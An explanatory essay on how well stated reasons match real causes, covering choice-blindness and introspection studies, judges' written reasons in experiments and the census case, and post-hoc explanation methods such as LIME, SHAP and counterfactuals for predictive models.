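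People noticed at once in only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps, and in no more than 26 per cent when those who later said they had noticed are included. How similar the two faces were made no difference. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice choice blindness. People who raised no objection explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, which can't have been what attracted them to their original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while looking at a picture of a solemn woman.

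Independent raters found the explanations for swapped photographs just as detailed, emotional and confident as those for photographs people had actually chosen. Johansson and colleagues say that, on a radical reading, this casts suspicion on the ordinary explanations as well. That inference seems hasty. Any explanation a person gives for choosing a photograph she didn't choose will be wrong, but she might still have correctly explained why she chose the other one.

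A more damaging objection is that people may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's *Digest* that interviews afterwards had confirmed that the effect was real, and that people weren't just afraid to say that something odd was going on. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this more directly in two computer experiments. In the first, 41 people chose between colour photographs. In 8 of the 30 trials, the computer showed them the picture they had rejected, and they had to explain why they had chosen it. They pointed out 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. The experimenters then told them about the swaps, gave them a sheet showing all the pairs, and asked which ones had been swapped. People picked out 83 per cent of the swaps they had let pass, and wrongly picked about 3 per cent of the unswapped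 pairs. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened more after a swap than after the right picture, whether or not they mentioned the swap.

The evidence from the second experiment, which used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, is weaker. The 23 participants pointed out 60 per cent of the swaps, but later recognised only 29 per cent of those they hadn't mentioned. They may have noticed more swaps and forgotten them, because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, or they may never have noticed them. Their pupils widened after these swaps too, which Grassi and colleagues take as a sign of noticing, but pupils might also react to a mismatch that the person isn't aware of. The samples are also small, with pupil data from 35 people in the first experiment and 21 in the second.

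Grassi and colleagues rely partly on people's accounts of themselves, which is awkward in a study of whether such accounts are reliable. In the second experiment, only 11 of 20 people mentioned the swaps before the experimenters explained them, but all 22 who answered the question afterwards said they had noticed. Some of them may have said so only because they had been told about the swaps.

Their results may not fully apply to experiments that use sleight of hand. Someone who sees the wrong picture on a screen can blame the computer or a wrong keypress, but a photograph that the experimenter hands over is harder to dispute. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) report that trained magicians questioned 56 people in Buenos Aires shortly before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. The magicians secretly reversed some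 of each person's answers to a political questionnaire and then asked for the reasons behind them. People noticed something wrong with 40 per cent of the 131 reversed answers that they had to justify, but they thought they had made a mistake, and nobody suspected a trick. In a much larger online version, participants requested corrections to 45 per cent of the reversed answers. Even when they accepted reversed answers, they were less confident in them than in their own. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection, though some participants may have had conscious doubts that they didn't act on.

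A false outcome is probably easiest to accept when the original choice was close. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people were more likely to point out a swap if they had been confident of their choice. In *People confabulate with high confidence*, Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021) recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they looked at a face and a spiral, one on top of the other, and chose which to concentrate on. A computer inferred each choice from the recording, but displayed the opposite one in a quarter of the trials. People who accepted this false feedback were more confident than those who contradicted it, especially when the signal in the recording had been weak. However, the computer had identified the right image only 78 per cent of the time in training. Whenever it misread someone, its "false" feedback would have been true, so some of the confident people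 may have been right.

Whether the speaker noticed the swap may not matter much to someone who has to rely on the stated reason. In Grassi and colleagues' first experiment, ten people never mentioned a swap. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. These people seem to have known what they had chosen, and they still gave a false explanation when asked.

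### Homes, films and a hundred choices

People do much better when they choose by weighing the features of their options. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) report five studies with 1,144 people, of whom 723 made choices and 421 tried to work out how someone else had chosen. Each chooser made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described both options by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Afterwards, the choosers rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

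Morris and colleagues compared these ratings with the weights that best fitted each person's choices. In the standard model, an option's value is found by multiplying its score on each attribute by the weight the person gives that attribute, then adding the results. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.8 and the kitchen a weight of 0.2. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, so it is worth (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.76. Home B scores 0.5 and 1.0, so it is worth 0.60, and she chooses A. If her weights were reversed, she would choose B by 0.90 to 0.34. Researchers can learn a good deal about her weights from a hundred choices between varied homes, but little from a single choice.

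The full weighted sum best described only 40 per cent of the choosers. The rest seemed to use one or more of three shortcuts: relying on a single attribute, treating every attribute they cared about as equally important, or looking only at which option was better on each attribute, not by how much. Choosers also had to say which shortcuts they had used.

| | Homes (same choices for everyone) | Homes (different choices for each person) | Films |
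|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers' mean correlation | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| Choosers who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row matters because about half of the people choosing homes relied on one attribute and could get a perfect correlation by naming it. The others were still accurate, but they were less good at describing their method. Random guessing, however, would have been right about the method only about one time in six.

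The comparison with observers is the test that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. It is better than the job applicant version because it compares individuals instead of group averages. Morris and colleagues showed each observer all the choices that one particular chooser had made, and paid the observers more for more accurate answers. The choosers had no such incentive but were still more accurate. They evidently knew something that an outsider couldn't learn from watching them or from general knowledge about how people choose.

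It is less clear whether choosers were aware of weighing up the homes as they did it, or knew from past experience that, for example, they can't stand small rooms. Morris and colleagues doubt that past experience fully explains their accuracy, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate than the rest. The researchers accept that their data don't rule this out.

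They also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. The average forecast for the correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.44, about half the true figure. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody went higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average of 0.32. The experts' average forecast for the share of people who would describe their method correctly was 36 per cent, which was almost exactly right. The field seems to have drawn a slightly too pessimistic conclusion about self-knowledge from the stockings study.

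People varied widely around these averages. Some were almost perfect, while others did worse than chance, and questionnaires about how much insight people think they have into themselves didn't predict who would do well. The task may also have been unusually easy, because Morris and colleagues told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing and gave them a table of nine attributes, which people rarely have when choosing a real home.

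### Which causes people miss

Morris and colleagues asked people to divide the credit among nine printed attributes, all sensible reasons for choosing a home or a film. The shoppers had to think of position themselves, or accept it as a reason when an interviewer mentioned it. Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that people will do well on the first task and badly on the second. Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports when the real influence is easy to notice and is a plausible cause with few plausible rivals. For example, they noted that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can report to some extent how they weigh evidence, and attributed this to formal training in what to look for.

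The choosers' advantage over their observers is harder for the theory to explain. Nisbett and Wilson might reply that people have private knowledge of what they are paying attention to, and that a chooser could remember looking mainly at size without any access to how she turned that into a decision. But if she can reliably report which attributes she relied on and roughly how much, she already knows much of what people want to know when they ask why she chose a home.

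People seem to report fairly well on attributes they deliberately weigh and rules they have learned to apply. They do badly with influences that don't look like reasons, such as where something is on a table, which words they have just memorised, or how many other people are in the room. They also misjudge anchors, which are figures or examples that pull an estimate towards them. In one study, 60 students estimated how people would behave on average in three experiments, and some first learned how one person had behaved. Those students said they had relied moderately on that example, whether it had influenced their estimates strongly or not at all. Framing, in which different wordings of the same facts lead to different choices, probably belongs with these influences, although Nisbett and Wilson didn't test it.

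Both kinds of influence can affect the same decision. A loan officer might accurately report that she weighed an applicant's debts against his income, but not know that his accent made the debts look worse. Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to social choices like this, where people may not want to know about their biases or admit to them.

The philosophical paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics misread the stockings experiment because they confuse a mental process with its causes, and introspection with reasoning about a choice or looking back on it. Suppose a shopper felt each pair, thought the last one was the sheerest, and chose it for that reason. She could report this correctly without knowing that the pair's position had made it seem sheerer. Its sheerness would be her motivating reason, and its position would explain why she thought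 it was the sheerest, just as Iago's trickery explains Othello's belief about Desdemona.

This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't make her answer a good causal explanation. A shopkeeper who wanted to sell more of one brand and believed his customers' explanations would look for sheerer stockings, when moving the ones he had to the right would be enough.

### Whether invented reasons are useful

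Reasons that people make up afterwards may still be useful to them. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, notes that much behaviour comes from habit, instinct and social norms instead of reasoning. When people rationalise, they work out what beliefs and desires would have made their behaviour sensible, and then often adopt them. Cushman argues that this lets them extract useful information from behaviour they never reasoned about. For example, a woman who always walks home the long way out of habit might tell a friend that she does it because the short way is badly lit. That isn't why she does it, but habits often have advantages, and if the short way really is dark, she has noticed something useful that she can tell a visitor.

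Thomas and Sarnecka reply that rationalising sometimes improves people's decisions by making their beliefs less accurate. For instance, if the woman exaggerated how dark the short way is, she might stick more firmly to a sensible habit. They think the main benefit of rationalising is social, because it makes people more predictable and therefore more attractive as partners in joint projects. Stafford challenges the premise in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, and later findings by Morris and by Grassi give him some support.

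Even if Cushman is right, a useful reason needn't have caused the behaviour it explains, but it can cause what the person does next. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), an experiment from the group that discovered choice blindness, found that people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted when they reached them through the wrong action, and that this changed their later preferences. The woman who walks home the long way might similarly come to believe her own explanation. If the council put up street lamps along the short way, she might start using it, even though the lighting had nothing to do with why she avoided it before.

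## Reasons given by judges and government agencies

A judge who gives reasons for a decision has less freedom afterwards than someone who tells a friend why she walks home the long way, who can take the short way tomorrow without causing any trouble. Suppose a judge lets a tenant keep a greyhound because the lease bans only noisy animals and greyhounds rarely bark. If another tenant of the same landlord keeps a rabbit, the judge would find it awkward to rule against that tenant, even though she has never mentioned rabbits.

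In his 1995 article *Giving Reasons*, the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that a reason is nearly always broader than the decision it supports, so a judge who gives one takes a position on cases that nobody has brought yet. She commits herself, at least provisionally, to deciding those cases the same way. If she sits on a higher court, her reasons can also commit other judges, because lower courts have to follow its precedents. Schauer thought that courts are sometimes right to give no reasons, partly because they may not want to commit themselves so broadly.

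Written reasons also let other people check a judge's legal reasoning. Jurors give no reasons for their verdicts, as *The Cambridge Handbook of Thinking and Reasoning* notes, whereas judges often do. A defendant who loses before a jury can challenge the evidence or the judge's instructions, but has no reasoning from the jurors to challenge. Writing an opinion is also supposed to make judges reason more carefully. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that the result seemed right until someone tried to set out the argument for it.

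An appeal court can check a judge's argument, and later courts can follow it, even if she thought of it after making up her mind. But having to write out her reasons makes her decide more carefully only if she might still change her decision as she writes.

### What an appeal court examines

An appeal court usually ignores what led the judge to a ruling and asks whether the law and the evidence support it. American appeal courts will even uphold a ruling on a ground the judge never mentioned. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court explained that it would be wasteful to send a case back to a court that had reached the right result for the wrong reason. The Court set a stricter rule for government agencies in the same case. A court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave, because a court that supplied a better ground would be making the agency's choice for it.

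There are good reasons not to investigate a judge's motives. If the argument in a judgment is sound, the losing party should have lost regardless of which judge heard the case. Motives are also hard to establish, and if judges are like the shoppers in the stockings experiment, they may not know all of their own. If motives were open to challenge, every losing party would have an incentive to allege a bad one, and judges would often have to testify about their own rulings.

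Bribery is an exception. Thomas Maloney, a judge in Chicago, took bribes to fix murder trials. William Bracy, who had not bribed him, was sentenced to death after a trial in his court. Bracy argued that Maloney had been harsher on defendants who didn't pay, to avoid suspicion that he was going easy on those who did. In *Bracy v. Gramley* (1997), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed Bracy to look for evidence of this. A defendant has a right to a judge with no stake in the result, so such a bias would matter even if every ruling Maloney made was legally defensible.

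### Two generals and two precedents

Something could influence a judge's ruling without appearing in the reasons the judge gives for it. To test this, Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an allied army in Bosnia with ammunition, fuel and officers, knowing that its soldiers were killing civilians. A trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting their crimes. The judges had to decide whether knowingly giving substantial help was enough for a conviction, or whether he must also have "specifically directed" his help at the crimes.

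Each judge received one of two generals and one of two precedents, in a two-by-two design. Ante Horvat was a Croat who regretted the bloodshed and later helped to run a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković was a Serb who had told the trial court that he only regretted that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Neither man's attitude has any bearing on whether he aided the crimes. One precedent, *Šainović*, expressly rejected the requirement of specific direction. The other, *Vasiljević*, included it in a definition, but only in passing. In their *Online Appendix*, Spamann and Klöhn list every judge's decision, which gives these numbers of convictions upheld:

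| | *Šainović* (favours conviction) | *Vasiljević* (favours the general) | Both precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat | 4 of 11 | 3 of 6 | 7 of 17 |
| Vuković | 7 of 7 | 6 of 8 | 13 of 15 |
| Both generals | 11 of 18 | 9 of 14 | 20 of 32 |

The judges upheld 87 per cent of Vuković's convictions and 41 per cent of Horvat's, a difference of 45 percentage points (Spamann and Klöhn write "45 percent"). The precedent had no detectable effect. If anything, judges upheld slightly more convictions with the precedent that favoured the general (64 per cent) than with the one that didn't (61 per cent). Law professors who had read a description of the experiment predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

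The judges' written reasons look much more like what the professors expected. Twenty of the 32 discussed the precedent, and many of the others wrote about the statute, the evidence or the general's knowledge of the crimes. No judge gave the general's character or nationality as a ground for the decision. One judge came closest, upholding Horvat's conviction "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over".

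This is strong evidence that judges' stated reasons can differ from what caused their decisions, but the study was very small. Three judges seem to have entered the wrong decision, since their reasons support the opposite one. Three more gave no reasons, and one of them said there had not been enough time. Correcting the apparent mistakes and dropping the judges without reasons reduces the gap between the two generals to 33 points. Even if the choice of general made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve. The generals also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't separate the effect of Horvat's regret from that of his nationality. Because each judge saw only one general, nobody can tell which judges would have decided differently for the other.

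### Attempts to repeat the result

A larger, preregistered American experiment found no evidence that judges favoured the more sympathetic party. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident, and found at best weak evidence that the law made a difference. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on a legal blog under the same title, the researchers add that they detected some bias towards plaintiffs. They also report that judges who were supposed to apply a flexible modern test, which looks for the place most closely connected with the dispute, tended to decide by an older rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened.

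Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) extended the war crimes experiment to 299 judges in seven countries in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging Around the World?* Judges upheld the unsympathetic general's conviction 9 percentage points more often than the sympathetic one's. Changing the precedent made a difference of 5 or 6 points. Chance could plausibly explain any of these differences. The 299 include the American judges from the first experiment, so the gap between the generals was presumably less than 9 points in the other six countries.

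The clearest bias was in sentencing. The instructions showed judges how to enter a sentence, using an example of 10, 25 or 40 years, and judges who saw a higher number tended to choose a longer sentence. Unlike a general's lack of remorse, the example number isn't a proper reason to change his sentence.

It is therefore uncertain how much sympathy affects judges' verdicts. There is better support for the narrower claim that judges write about precedents that have little effect on their decisions. Even among the judges who mentioned the precedent, the choice of precedent changed the rate of upheld convictions by only 10 or 11 percentage points, which could again be chance. The precedents don't seem to have been too obscure to follow, because *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports that 91 students from elite American law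 schools did the same task and were swayed by the precedent but not by the general's character.

Judges in China showed the opposite mismatch. China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite ordinary earlier decisions as the basis for a ruling, and most Chinese judges say in surveys that such decisions play at most a marginal role. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, gave 48 Chinese judges the war crimes case. Some received a third precedent, which strongly favoured the general because it was a disguised version of the real case the researchers had based theirs on. Of those judges, 60 per cent reversed the conviction, compared with 14 and 18 per cent of those who received the other two precedents. Only 29 per cent of the Chinese judges mentioned their precedent. This fairly clear omission matters because a litigant can't argue that the judge misread an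 earlier case if he doesn't know that the judge relied on it.

The American judges never saw this stronger precedent, and might have followed it if they had. Spamann and colleagues accept that some precedents plainly decide cases. For example, American courts have all followed *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 ruling that the constitution protects same-sex marriage. But *Obergefell* itself cites more than 100 precedents, none directly on point, and the researchers suspect that citations of this sort have little influence.

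### How writing reasons affects a decision

Judges who want a particular result can justify it with accepted legal reasoning in several ways. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) confirmed that legally irrelevant factors could influence Chinese judges, then examined how the judges justified their decisions. Some interpreted a legal standard or concept to suit the outcome. Others relied on their findings about whether a law applied, whether one event had caused another, or whether someone could have foreseen it. Some drew different conclusions from the same facts.

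The American judges' reasons in the war crimes case show how easily this can be done. Nine judges discussed *Vasiljević*, the precedent that helped the general, and seven declined to follow it. Several gave a standard and good legal reason, that the court had made its remark in passing. *Šainović* was open to a similar objection, but all five judges who discussed it in Vuković's case followed it, while only three of the six who discussed it in Horvat's case did. One of the other three accepted that *Šainović* had rejected specific direction, but acquitted Horvat because his help had not contributed enough to the crimes. When Spamann described the case to the law professors, he called that contribution undisputed. These numbers are far too small to prove anything about sympathy, and any of the judges may have been sincere. But a reader who saw only one of the judgments would have no reason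 to suspect that the general's character had mattered.

Requiring judges to write reasons before they decide might still improve their decisions. In Liu (2018), *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, some Chinese judges read material designed to make them dislike a defendant. The material had significantly less effect on those who had to write their reasons first. Making judges stop and think for a while helped similarly, so the benefit may come from the delay rather than the writing. When judges delegated the writing, as many do to their clerks, their biases grew stronger.

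This last result raises a concern about a court in Shenzhen that Liu and Li (2025) describe in *How do judges use large language models?*. Judges there make an initial decision, a language model generates reasoning to support it, and the judges revise the text. The model has no part in the initial decision, so its reasoning starts out only as a justification for it. The judges might change their minds when they read the argument, but they no longer have to find out for themselves whether they can write an opinion that supports the decision.

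Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, ran four preregistered experiments on another possible effect of giving reasons. They studied hard cases, where the legal rule and fairness favour different outcomes. For example, a tenant might miss a deadline by a day because she was in hospital. According to the summary on Katz's research page, *Judicial Decision Making*, judges who have to justify their decisions in writing tend to follow the formal rule more closely. This may be because it is easier to write that the tenant missed the deadline than to explain why she deserves an exception and another tenant doesn't. If so, the duty to give reasons may push judges towards whatever decision is easiest to justify. Language models seem to respond differently. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found that requiring reasons had little effect on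 the rulings of three models.

Evidence from outside the laboratory also indicates that officials behave differently when they have to explain themselves. Stiglitz (2025), in *Empty Reasons?*, studied a rule that required US contracting officials to give reasons for awarding certain contracts above a set value without competition. As intended, the rule substantially increased the chance that officials opened a contract to competition. Stiglitz also found signs that some of the more sophisticated parties had arranged contracts to avoid the threshold, which suggests that giving reasons was not an empty formality.

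### The census question

In each of the judge experiments, researchers had to compare groups to find out what had influenced the decisions. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court had an unusually full record of how one official had reached his decision.

About a week after Wilbur Ross became Secretary of Commerce in 2017, he began taking steps to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Census officials had not asked every household about citizenship since 1950, and government experts expected the question to deter many immigrants from replying. Ross's director of policy didn't know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". He tried to get the Department of Homeland Security, and then an immigration office in the Department of Justice, to request citizenship data. When that failed, he asked whether Ross could add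 the question without a request.

Commerce staff also suggested trying the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which enforces the Voting Rights Act, a law against racial discrimination in voting. The division showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General directly. In December 2017, the Justice Department sent a letter saying it needed better citizenship data to enforce the Act. Commerce staff and advisers had contributed heavily to the letter. The Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of providing the data, but the Justice Department declined. In March 2018, Ross announced that he was reinstating the question at the Justice Department's request.

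States, cities and campaigners sued. The government's first file on the decision contained the Justice Department's letter. Ross then added a memo disclosing that he had been considering the question for some time and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers argued that the file must be incomplete, and eventually obtained more than 12,000 pages of internal documents, which showed that the Voting Rights Act had played an insignificant role in the decision.

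Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Court, held that Ross had considered the evidence and could sensibly conclude that better data were worth the risk of fewer replies, so the decision was "reasonable and reasonably explained". He also held that Ross's only stated reason, enforcing the Voting Rights Act, "seems to have been contrived", and sent the decision back to the department. Four justices joined Roberts on the first point and the other four on the second, so only he held both.

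Roberts did not object to Ross having wanted the question from the start. He wrote that new ministers arrive with policies they favour and may properly ask their lawyers to find a legal basis for them. Nor would it have mattered if Ross had also had political reasons, since most agency decisions are made partly for such reasons. The Court was therefore willing to let an agency leave out some of its reasons, but not to let it give one that had no real role in the decision. The Court did not know why Ross wanted the question, but it concluded that his stated reason had played no real part because he already wanted the question when his department solicited the request for it.

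### Whether an adequate reason is enough

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for himself and two others, thought the case should have ended once the Court found Ross's explanation adequate. He pointed out that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. Because opponents of any major policy can easily accuse officials of hiding their motives, Thomas feared that courts would face endless demands for internal documents. He allowed that a false reason might matter in the rare case where the record showed it had played no part in the decision, but he thought the evidence against Ross fell far short of that. Justice Samuel Alito went further, writing that the federal judiciary has "no authority to stick its nose into" whether Ross's stated reasons were his real ones, as quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves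 Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*.

Roberts replied that agencies have to explain themselves so that courts and the public can scrutinise their genuine reasons, and that accepting contrived ones would defeat the purpose. This seems right. Critics of the census question could have spent months showing that the Justice Department already had enough data without giving Ross a reason to change his mind, because he had never wanted the question for the sake of that data. A false reason also commits an official to very little. If the Justice Department had later lost interest in the data, as it more or less had before the decision, Ross would presumably still have wanted the question.

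Thomas has a stronger point about what officials will learn from the case. They may conclude that Ross's mistake was leaving a paper trail. A more careful official could choose a respectable reason at the start, mention it in every email, and never write down the real one. The Supreme Court did not rule that the citizenship question was unlawful, so the department could in principle have tried again with a different explanation, but the government gave up and held the 2020 census without the question. The ruling probably does encourage some officials to hide their motives better, but it also forces them to find a reason that fits their actions from the beginning, which Ross's staff found difficult.

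### When courts demand the real reason

American courts sometimes care whether a stated reason is the real one, but hardly at all whether it is a good one. Lawyers in a jury trial can remove a certain number of prospective jurors without explanation, but not because of their race. If the other side objects, the lawyer has to give a reason. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor said he had removed a man because of his long, unkempt hair. The Supreme Court held that the reason doesn't have to be sensible, as long as it isn't race and the trial judge believes it is genuine. Judges often check this by comparing jurors. If the prosecutor kept a white juror whose hair was just as long, hair probably wasn't the reason. Lawyers call a false reason like this a pretext.

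These cases differ from an ordinary appeal partly because the law prohibits certain causes for a decision, and a good justification can't answer a complaint that the decision had one of those causes. A lawyer may lawfully remove a juror for having long hair, even though that is a poor reason, but may not remove one because of race, even if the removal could be justified on other grounds. The same applies to a decision made because of a bribe.

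The census case doesn't fit that explanation, since the Court never identified a forbidden motive. The important fact there was that Congress had left the choice to Ross. He could lawfully have added the question or left it out, so the fact that a reasonable person might have added it is little evidence that he used his discretion properly. An appeal on a point of law, by contrast, is supposed to have a right answer, which the appeal court can work out for itself from the same statutes and precedents. The first judge's motives can't make that answer wrong.

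That works well when the law is clear, but less well in a case like the generals', where 32 experienced judges given nearly identical papers split 20 to 12 and most of them could write a respectable paragraph for either side. A good argument for convicting Vuković doesn't show that a judge who didn't dislike him would have ruled against him. Courts still don't investigate judges' motives in such cases, because the inquiry would be slow and intrusive and would rarely find anything. Instead, they usually have several judges hear an appeal together, so at least the result doesn't depend on one judge's sympathies.

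## Explanations computed from outside a predictive model

A statistical model that scores loan applications or predicts which patients will fall ill doesn't produce written reasons for its output, and it can't be questioned. Many of these models combine thousands of small calculations in ways that no person can follow, so a bank that uses one may have no list of deducted points to look up. But the bank can run the model as often as it likes, including on invented applications, and several popular explanation methods need nothing more. A second program sends the model altered applications, records how its output changes, and turns the results into a post-hoc explanation.

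### Fitting a simple model nearby

One of the best known of these programs is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It works on any model because it never looks inside. Suppose a model gives an applicant an 80 per cent chance of defaulting on her loan. LIME explains the prediction in four steps:

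1. It makes thousands of altered copies of her application, changing some of the features (the separate items of information, such as income or debt) in each.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the predictions.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles her real application.
4. It fits a simple model to the predictions, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and matches the heavily weighted copies most closely.

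LIME uses the simple model as the explanation. If that model adds a lot of risk for her debts and subtracts a little for her income, LIME reports that her debts counted against her and her income helped. In a medical example from the paper, LIME lists a patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it.

In symbols, let f be the original model, x the application and g a candidate simple model. LIME looks for the g that minimises

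L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z, so L is large when g gets nearby copies wrong. The weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D measures how different the copy is from the original application and the user chooses σ. With σ set to 1, a copy at distance 1 counts about 37 per cent as much as the original, and one at distance 2 counts less than 2 per cent as much. Ω(g) penalises complexity and can rule out any g that uses more than a set number of features.

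### Sharing out a prediction

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a method from game theory for dividing a joint cost or gain. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates the method with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, the ride costs $10, and Bob adds another $10 when he joins. If Bob books first, it costs $15, and Alice adds $5. Averaged over the two orders, Alice adds $7.50 and Bob $12.50. These averages, called Shapley values, are what each should pay of the $20 fare.

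SHAP treats the features as passengers and the prediction as the fare. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the prediction when only those features are known. The second bracket is therefore the change in the prediction when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so SHAP programs usually estimate the values from a sample.

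Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values have three properties. The contributions and the starting value add up to the prediction. A missing feature gets a contribution of zero. And if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to the output as before, whichever other features are present, the contribution assigned to that feature does not fall.

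Most models can't score an application with the income left blank, so SHAP needs a definition of leaving a feature out. Lundberg and Lee define v(S), the value of a set S of known features, as the average prediction for people who share the applicant's values for those features. That average is hard to estimate, so programs often fill in the missing features with values from other applicants, as if the features were unrelated.

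The two versions can give different answers. Suppose a model ignores debt but penalises certain postcodes, where people tend to owe more. Under the original definition, learning that someone has large debts lowers her expected score, because she probably lives in one of those postcodes. Debt then gets a negative value, although the model never uses it. The shortcut correctly gives debt a value of zero, but it may score people who couldn't exist, with one applicant's rent and another's address. The shortcut seems the better choice for someone who wants to know what the model did with her application.

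The explanation also depends on who she is compared with. In the bank's original points model, suppose everyone starts with 635 points and the average applicant loses 10 for postcode and 5 for debt, so the average score is 620. The refused applicant lost 40 and 15. SHAP gives her postcode −30 and her debt ratio −10, which together take 620 down to her score of 580. This is a good explanation. But if the bank compares her only with her neighbours, who all lost the same 40 points, her postcode gets zero. If their debts are average too, her debt ratio still gets −10 and is the only factor left, as in the bank's misleading letter. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues for treating the comparison group as part of the question rather than a technical setting.

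### Finding the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant what would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes searching for an altered application x′ that gets the desired result y′ while staying as close as possible to the real one. The search minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large if the altered application misses the desired result, and the second is large if the altered application differs a lot from the original. The program raises λ until the result is close enough to the desired one.

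The distance d adds up the changes in all the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies between people, measured as the median distance from the median. If this variation is £8,000 for income and 10 percentage points for the debt ratio, earning £4,000 more counts as a distance of 0.5, and cutting the debt ratio by 20 points counts as 2. If either change would get her the loan, the program will choose the pay rise, though she might find it easier to pay off a credit card. This way of measuring distance also tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

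The refused applicant wouldn't get her loan just by clearing her debts. If the points model deducts points only for debt and postcode, every counterfactual explanation must therefore include a new postcode. She can hardly act on that, but it tells her that her postcode counted against her, which the bank's letter left out.

A model with more features usually has many counterfactuals, and searches that start from different random points will find different ones. A counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged doesn't show that the feature was irrelevant. The 2017 paper tested a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some of the counterfactuals for black students changed their race, which showed that the model's treatment of them depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged,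 although the model had used their race too.

### Two rules with the same explanation

A bank with only two features, income and debt, might use either of two rules. Rule A refuses an applicant if either feature is bad. Rule B refuses only if both are. An applicant with a bad income and bad debts is refused under both rules, and SHAP compares her with someone whose income and debts are both good. Count approval as 1 and refusal as 0. There are two orders in which the good features can turn bad:

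| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Income turns bad first | Income −1, debt 0 | Income 0, debt −1 |
| Debt turns bad first | Income 0, debt −1 | Income −1, debt 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | Income −½, debt −½ | Income −½, debt −½ |

Under rule A, the first feature to turn bad causes the refusal and the second changes nothing, while under rule B the refusal comes only with the second. The averages are identical, so the same explanation fits two different decision processes, and the applicant can't learn from it which rule she faces. If she pays off her debts and applies again, she will get the loan under rule B but not under rule A, where her refusal is overdetermined and she has to fix both features.

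Other settings would separate the rules. If the applicant is compared with someone who has a good income and bad debts, income gets −1 and debt gets 0 under rule B. Both get 0 under rule A, because that person would have been refused too. LIME gives each feature −½ under both rules if it weights all four combinations of good and bad equally. If it counts only the applicant's own case and the cases one change away, it gives each feature −1 under rule B and 0 under rule A. But an applicant who sees two zeros under rule A might conclude that neither her income nor her debts mattered, when either was enough for her to be refused.

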